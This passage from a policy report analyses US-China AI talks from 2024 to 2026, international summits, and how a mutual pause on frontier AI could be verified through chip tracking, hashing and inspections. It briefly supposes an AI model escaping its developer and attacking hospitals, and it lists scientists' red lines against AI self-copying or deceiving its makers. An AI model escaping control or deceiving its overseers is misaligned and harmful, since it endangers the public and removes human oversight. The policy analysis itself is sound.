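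Offering training chips would be more attractive to China but more dangerous for America, because China could stockpile them during the pause and use them all at once if it decided to abandon the pause. How many Washington could safely offer would depend on whether it could see what China was doing with them.

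## What have talks between governments produced?

The American and Chinese governments have been discussing AI since 2024, though Washington has never offered China chips in return for a limit on it. At first diplomats handled the subject separately from trade, but in 2026 the officials who negotiate tariffs took it over. After each meeting, each government publishes its own account, known as a readout. A point that appears in both readouts is fairly safe to treat as agreed.

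### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on a single day, 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side.

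American officials told reporters before the talks that they would not negotiate over their technology controls. Afterwards the White House called the talks "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and had argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology.

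Each side used the meeting partly to complain about the other. The two governments announced no agreement and held no second round while Biden was president.

### The nuclear promise

Biden and Xi promised in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the promise in their accounts of the meeting. In May, an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to make this commitment, which the United States, Britain and France had already made.

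It was an easy promise to make, since neither government wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war, and the Communist Party closely guards its command of the armed forces. The promise covers the decision to fire but not the systems that inform that decision, so an AI could still wrongly report incoming missiles to a general with ten minutes to respond. Neither government can check what the other has installed in its command bunkers.

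### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Pioneer's *Trump Xi Summit 2026 Donald Trump claims fantastic trade deals with China* (2026) reports that he claimed progress on AI, trade, aviation and agriculture. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the visit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry.

Outside experts read the summit differently. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a new Board of Trade would bargain over "non-sensitive goods" and leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room". A more hopeful analysis from Fudan University says the meeting brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

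Trade negotiators from both countries discussed AI in New York on 20 September, when Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes economic and trade talks and mentions the AI discussion in one sentence.

Xi met Trump at the White House four days later. According to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), Xi said the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", which sounds like a complaint about chip controls. He also asked for human control over AI and joint work against its misuse. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Trump resisted curbs, and Reuters reported that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

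*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the written results from both governments, and the two versions match almost word for word. The two countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whereas China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. Beijing's announcement a day later didn't use the term. The difference is small, but it is a reason to check what else in the American account Beijing has confirmed.

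The incident channel could help in an emergency. If a Chinese model escaped from its developer and began attacking American hospitals, Beijing could tell Washington that nobody had ordered the attack, which might prevent a war. But Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The channel would also be used only after something had gone wrong, and neither government promised to stop the project responsible.

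CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Bessent described a similarly modest purpose on 10 November, saying the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

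### What did they agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Reports differ widely on what they agreed about AI.

The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. On AI, it records only Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate more closely against safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". Almost the same words as Xi's phrase appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative that China published in October 2023. The readout doesn't mention military AI or guardrails.

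Bessent gave a stronger version on American television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the talks included this.

The "minimum guardrails" come from an interview Trump gave to NBC on the day of the meeting. He said both leaders thought it good to have at least some minimal limits, which is looser than the agreement in the headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). A Hong Kong report, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026), adds that when the interviewer asked what the minimum was, Trump replied that they hadn't discussed definitions.

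Both governments have said publicly that they want to keep talking about AI safety. The only evidence for the promise about military AI is Bessent's statement, and the only evidence for the guardrails is Trump's. Bessent may well be right, since Xi had already accepted a narrower promise about nuclear weapons. But if he is, China chose to leave its side of the agreement out of its readout, so there is no Chinese text to hold it to.

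Even Bessent's version is ambiguous. In the same interview he spoke of "any military decisions" and of major operations, which are very different things. Volny, in the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve the whole operation. A general who launches a thousand drones and lets them choose targets might satisfy the looser rule. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

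Both militaries have reasons to keep the rule loose. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. He also warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

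### Would Trump accept any limit?

In his speech to the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, and would not let it happen. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful handling. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* both contrast his position with Xi's request for human control.

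Trump sounded more flexible after he left the podium. The next day, he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". According to Frudd, he also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the rules would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

These remarks are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies telling America what to do but minds a private understanding with Xi less. That would leave room for a bilateral deal. But a ban on "anything to control or stifle" AI would cover a bilateral pause too, and halting frontier development would surely make American technology companies much less valuable. He seems willing to consider only limits that wouldn't slow anyone down much.

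### The wider forums

The first big international meeting on the dangers of frontier AI took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. China attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named problems of control as one possible cause. They promised to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, but didn't promise to limit anything.

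A follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 got closer to a rule for when to stop. The United States and 26 other countries agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China took part but didn't sign. Separately, 16 companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

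That may be the closest any Chinese developer has come to an international promise to stop. But it is voluntary, and each company decides for itself how much risk is too much.

The two governments reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and the United States refused. The statement contained much less about catastrophe than the Bletchley text. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry.

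In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their own AI. Each government supported the other's resolution, which was easy because neither is binding or covers military AI.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's job is to summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks, without telling governments what to do. The United States opposed even this limited role. A month later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that America would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

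China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Li Qiang announced in July 2025 and wanted to base in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to share the benefits of AI with poorer countries and to coordinate national rules and technical standards. It could later become a place to negotiate limits on AI, but Li didn't propose any. American officials would have been suspicious anyway. Three days before his speech, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

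### What the scientists asked for

Chinese and Western scientists have asked for much more than their governments have. Their best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose regular participants include Andrew Yao, the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, they asked governments to define red lines that, if crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies. They also wanted AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing the following March, they proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities.

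In Venice in September 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked governments to agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies. They also asked for developers to prove their systems are safe and for research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could check.

None of these statements calls for a halt to all frontier development. But a government that enforced the Beijing list would have to stop any project that broke one of its rules. The rule on self-improvement might already affect companies that use AI to do AI research. American companies have taken this furthest, so the rule would probably slow them first.

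An older dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University began in 2019 and deals with military AI. It has produced a shared glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese. The confusion over "major military actions" after Shenzhen shows why the two sides need one.

China's draft export controls echo some of the scientists' proposals by singling out AI that copies itself or is very good at hacking. But governments have achieved little together. A separate open letter, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked countries to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. That deadline is close, and they have agreed on none for frontier models.

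### Which government refused what?

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul statement on risk thresholds, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul principles for military AI, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
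| Military AI declaration in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Members of the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |

China and America have each supported some international agreements on AI and stayed out of others. America changed its position when Trump replaced Biden, while China has been more consistent. China favors the United Nations, where it has many friends among developing countries, and general declarations that commit it to little. It did not join the two Seoul texts, which came closer to setting specific limits on what a government or developer may do.

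Beijing could fairly answer that America and its allies organised those meetings and that Washington was tightening its chip controls at the same time. Still, voting for a panel that writes reports commits a government to nothing, so the vote is weak evidence of its intentions.

### Talks alone, or talks plus trade?

The 2024 nuclear promise came from talks alone. Biden offered no tariff cuts or chips in return, and two weeks later he expanded the chip controls. The Geneva talks were also separate from trade, even though Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and other goods the same day.

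The agreements of 2026 are harder to classify as persuasion or pressure because Bessent and He Lifeng run both the trade talks and the AI dialogue. Taiwan's United Daily News reports that officials prepared the dialogue's next round as part of the trade talks. In the same months, the two governments discussed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American crops, and the tariff truce that expires in January.

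Discussing AI and chips at the same meetings doesn't prove that the two governments traded one for the other. If China had been offering AI talks in exchange for easier access to chips, it might have withdrawn them over the new chip rules, and it didn't. Both governments seem to want a channel for communicating about AI incidents for its own sake, much as Washington and Moscow wanted a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. No account of these meetings describes an American threat that produced any of the AI agreements.

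The link to trade may matter more if relations worsen. China suspended its nuclear talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan, and it could also suspend an AI dialogue run by its trade negotiators.

The next round of that dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, and it isn't yet clear what, if anything, it produced. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the truce will probably be on the agenda.

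### Has either government proposed a pause?

None of these agreements limits how capable a model may be, so a company in either country could build a superintelligence without breaking any of them. The two that come closest, on nuclear weapons and military decisions, restrict what militaries may let AI do.

Neither government is publicly known to have formally proposed a mutual pause to the other. Neither is known to have rejected one either, though Trump's speech in Shenzhen leaves little doubt that he would. Some American politicians want a pause. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress in November to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". She doesn't speak for the administration, and she was asking for an American law rather than an offer to Beijing.

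China's silence is in some ways the more surprising. In Shenzhen, Xi could have proposed a mutual pause, knowing that Trump would almost certainly refuse. China would have looked responsible to other countries, and its companies could have carried on as before. Beijing made a similar offer in 2024, when it proposed that the nuclear powers sign a treaty promising never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise Washington has long been unwilling to make.

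Chinese leaders have not yet proposed a pause, though that would be the easiest offer for them to make. Perhaps they don't want one even in principle, because it would leave them in second place. They may also worry that a future American president would accept, or that calling for a halt would alarm investors in Chinese companies.

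## Could each side check that the other had stopped?

Whether an agreement to pause could replace pressure depends largely on how well Washington and Beijing could each check that the other had stopped. A government that would notice a secret restart in time doesn't have to trust its rival or force it to comply, because it can restart its own work in response. One that might not notice until too late has little reason to rely on a promise and good reason to keep using chip controls and threats.

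It might need to be almost 99% sure, like the leaders in the earlier payoff example who feared domination as much as catastrophe.

A complete shutdown would be fairly easy to check, since an idle data centre uses little electricity. A pause would be harder to check because chips would keep running existing models for customers, and inspectors would have to work out whether the chips were also being used to train a stronger one.

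### What would inspectors do?

Most proposals start with chips, much as nuclear inspectors start with uranium and plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how countries declare their nuclear material and inspectors check those declarations on site. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing power could play a similar role, because nobody can build frontier AI without a lot of it.

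According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that a country's declared chips are doing what it claims and that it has no undeclared chips doing something else.

Each government would begin by declaring where its AI chips are. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start at once if inspectors had access. They prefer following chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because only a few factories make the chips, while many small sites working together can do the work of one large data centre.

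Future chips might report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply to work out the farthest away it could be. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply from somewhere else.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of a data centre to turn the passing data into short codes called hashes. Nobody can reconstruct the data from a hash, but if the operator later changes the data, it no longer matches the hash. Inspectors could then pick some hashes and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking.

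Inspectors could check what a developer's chips had been doing by re-running part of the work. If the chips were used to answer questions with an approved model, that model should give the same answers a second time. Inspectors wouldn't need to repeat much. If they re-ran a random 1% of jobs, they would have about a 95% chance of catching a developer who had faked 300 jobs.

Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions sends out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. But developers keep finding ways to train models with less communication.

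Power meters would give inspectors a rough check on the total computing done at a data centre. If the centre used far more electricity than its declared work should need, inspectors would ask what else it had been used for. Scher and Thiergart doubt that electricity use alone could distinguish training from other work, because a determined government would disguise the training.

The remaining methods depend on people. Engineers could report violations confidentially, inspectors could interview them, and intelligence agencies could keep spying. Baker and colleagues think these methods are the most ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

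| Method | What it could show | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, counting and cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Yes, with access |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large undeclared sites | In use already, but unreliable for small sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Yes, but effectiveness uncertain |
| Slow links between chips | That large-scale training would be impractical | Close, using existing technology |
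| Power meters | Unexplained computing | Meters exist; reliable analysis doesn't |
| Network devices and re-running work | Whether declared work is genuine | Prototypes and designs |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip is doing | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied needed years of research. Companies have since begun building some of the equipment. One of them is Amodo, whose *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists power monitors, network devices and proof that a computer's memory has been erased among the tools an agreement might need. Amodo would profit from such an agreement, but its list also shows how much remains to be built.

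### Two designs for an agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025. They estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, which might last for decades.

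Their draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. The upper limit is very low. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that many calculations, and China's draft export controls use a threshold 100 times higher than the limit.

Such a low limit makes cheating easier to hide. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10^24 calculations in about a month, using about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. The treaty would therefore ban anyone from keeping more than 16 of these chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips would need about five years to do the same work.

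The treaty would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today would take about 4 × 10^23, which is below the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

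The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, allows much more development. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches about the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that the countries would first declare their computing power and temporarily stop new training while they negotiated the rest of the deal.

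Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, describes how each side would check the other. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. The AI Futures Project expects the governments to find 98.5% of the chips, and calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

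| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When models stop improving | As soon as possible | 2035 |
| Length of the pause | Possibly decades | About five years |
| Limit before then | 10^24 calculations for new models | A ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Research into better AI | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Allowed, but open to the other side |
| Response to a breakout | Sanctions, then disruption if necessary | Destruction of computing power built after the deal |

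MIRI worries that any AI strong enough to automate AI research would already be too dangerous, so its halt begins early. Plan A accepts that risk so that highly capable but closely guarded AI systems can help solve the safety problem. The plan would also give China years to catch up before the pause and set a shared limit afterwards.

Plan A's most unusual feature is that it would make new computing power easy to destroy in case of a breakout. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), which summarises an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the centres could be built in third countries. America might build in Mongolia, and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's machines without starting a world war. It is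 hard to imagine Beijing accepting an American kill switch, though Washington would have to accept a Chinese one too.

By their account, the initial checking equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. That is very little compared with what companies spend on AI. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own assessment lists core work as not started or behind schedule. He also rejects the claim that such a deal needs no trust, because the two countries would still have to trust the original declarations, the equipment, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes.

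The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related point that the plan explains how to make computing visible but not how the two countries would make decisions. If China wanted to raise the ceiling and America didn't, even perfect inspections wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

### How long could a pause last?

In the working paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Li Gan studies how the risk of a breakout changes during a pause. The paper's numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the argument, so its dates aren't forecasts.

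The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it slows down as it approaches. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it takes to catch up is:

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the ratio of this borrowed progress to the follower's own progress when the leader halts. If u is 3.9 and δ is 13%, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader and also needs 12 months. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and chose his inputs to reproduce it. The 81% follows from those inputs,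 and nobody has measured it.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly restarts on the first day needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond.

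Gan then asks whether the countries would keep the agreement. Each country gets 2.5 if both stop, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If the cheating is caught in time, both race. Cheating therefore has no advantage once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because a cheater can then expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is what it would get if both stopped.

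When inspectors have less time, they must work faster to maintain that 32% chance, which costs more. Stopping together is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections. At Gan's basic price, 1.5 buys enough inspection only if a cheat needs at least 6.9 months to catch up.

| Cost of monitoring | Catch-up time needed | How long cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
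| Half the basic cost | 3.4 months | Through month 31.8 |
| Basic cost | 6.9 months | Through month 18.9 |
| Double the basic cost | 13.8 months | It never starts |

The half-cost figure needs some care because Gan's game stops applying after month 31.8 of the 36-month pause he models. From then on, the planned restart would come before a side that cheated could catch up. This doesn't mean that cooperation has failed.

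Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, far longer than any of these periods. If Gan's equations are extended to 60 months, cooperation at half the basic cost would end at about month 37. By month 48, a side that cheated would need only about two months to catch up.

The dates could easily be earlier or later. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify that they do it, cooperation at the basic cost lasts through month 25.5. But Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond to an American breakout. If that period shrinks as well, the date can fall to month 12.4.

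The follower in the model is also weaker than China. The follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power, whereas China has about 6% of America's. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so China's own research would run at about a quarter of America's speed. In the case Gan reports that is closest to China's, cooperation lasts only until month 8. If the two sides have equal computing power and the follower learns nothing from the leader, cooperation never starts at the basic cost, which adds to the risk of offering China training chips in return for a pause.

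In the model, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time. Cutting that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at Gan's basic cost.

Plan A has a good defence against all this. Gan assumes that the cheating side secretly restarts its whole programme, but under Plan A it would have only the few chips that inspectors had missed. If nearly all the chips are in data centres where inspectors would quickly notice a restart, five years is much more plausible. Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen level is decisive, but in his example the leader can wait out the full 36 months, fall behind, and still reach the most advanced stage first.

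The model is therefore more useful for identifying what makes a pause fragile than for predicting how long one would last. Cheap, fast inspections matter more than the size of the lead, and a long pause needs stricter checks in its later years.

### Would inspections work in China?

An American who inspected Chinese data centres might learn things that China wants to hide, because its army uses commercial models and its companies compete with American ones. A full list of data centres would also help anyone planning to sabotage them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes this conflict between openness and security as a basic difficulty of any AI agreement. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out lost secrecy. If Beijing included it, the monitoring cost might be more than double that in his basic case, and then no agreement would start.

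Engineers have tried to design checks that reveal less. Hashes and re-running computations would let inspectors confirm what a data centre did without taking copies of its models. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the two countries wouldn't need a chip that both trust. But inspectors who learned only the total amount of computing would miss a lot of cheating, according to the article, so China would have to reveal more than that. The United States would too, since Chinese inspectors would be visiting OpenAI and Anthropic.

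One-party rule also makes it harder for insiders to expose a secret project in China. An American engineer who discovered one could go to a journalist, a member of Congress or a court. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector could be imprisoned for spying, especially since China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023. China has no independent press to investigate, and the Party could damage the engineer's career or punish their family without a trial.

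A treaty could require each country to make such reports legal and let engineers travel abroad with their families to speak to inspectors. In 2002 the United Nations gave its weapons inspectors the right to arrange such interviews with Iraqis, but they struggled to get private interviews even inside Iraq. Whistleblowers would probably tell Beijing more about America than they would tell Washington about China, so the United States would need to rely more on equipment and spying. Baker and colleagues want six largely independent kinds of checking, partly so that an agreement can survive if one of them fails.

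Either side could also run a hidden data centre. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. Satellites could probably find a site with 100,000 advanced chips, but several smaller sites inside ordinary factories would be much harder to spot.

Sales records help less in China than Plan A's figure suggests. They don't show where smuggled chips ended up, and Washington has little independent information about how many chips Huawei makes, so American inspectors would need access to the factories as well as the data centres. The chip controls leave China with fewer chips to hide, but they also encourage smuggling and push production into Chinese factories that Washington can't see.

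Inspections can make a useful secret project larger, slower and more likely to leak, but they can't prove that a country has nothing hidden. Whether they are enough depends on how much a country could achieve with a few thousand hidden chips, which will change as training methods improve.

### When has China let inspectors in?

China has accepted foreign inspectors before, including in private industry. It has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since the treaty took effect in 1997, and it has declared former weapons facilities and hosted hundreds of international inspections, many at ordinary chemical plants. Companies may protect trade secrets during these inspections, for example by covering equipment unrelated to the treaty. An AI agreement could use similar rules.

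The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. No member has ever used this right, so nobody knows whether China would allow such an inspection. The United States weakened its own commitment in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. American officials have said they can't certify China's full compliance because of its research on certain drugs and toxins, and routine visits to declared sites haven't settled those doubts.

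China also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some civilian nuclear sites. As a recognised nuclear power, it chooses which sites to offer and excludes its weapons programme. A similar arrangement for AI would be useless if the army could train models at sites closed to inspectors.

American pressure has opened Chinese records at least once. For years Beijing stopped American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law under which those companies could be expelled from American exchanges if the inspections remained blocked. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and in December the regulators said they had received complete access during their work in Hong Kong. But shortly before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced they would leave the New York exchange, which may have kept some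 sensitive records out of reach.

China was much less open about COVID-19. It allowed a World Health Organization team into Wuhan in early 2021, but members complained that they couldn't get raw data on the first patients. That July, Beijing rejected a plan for further work that included audits of the city's laboratories. This is a worrying precedent because foreigners would most need information from China after an AI accident, which is also when Chinese officials would have the most reason to hide it.

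Beijing has accepted inspection at declared sites, under rules that applied to many countries, and where a valuable market was at stake. It hasn't opened its military programmes to inspectors, but an AI pause would require access to anything the army uses to train advanced models.

The two governments could test the monitoring equipment before either agreed to pause. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to find out whether their monitoring methods worked. They used the results to finish the verification rules for a treaty they had signed 14 years earlier but not ratified. China and America could start with one data centre each, running models that are already public, and let engineers from both countries try to fool the equipment.
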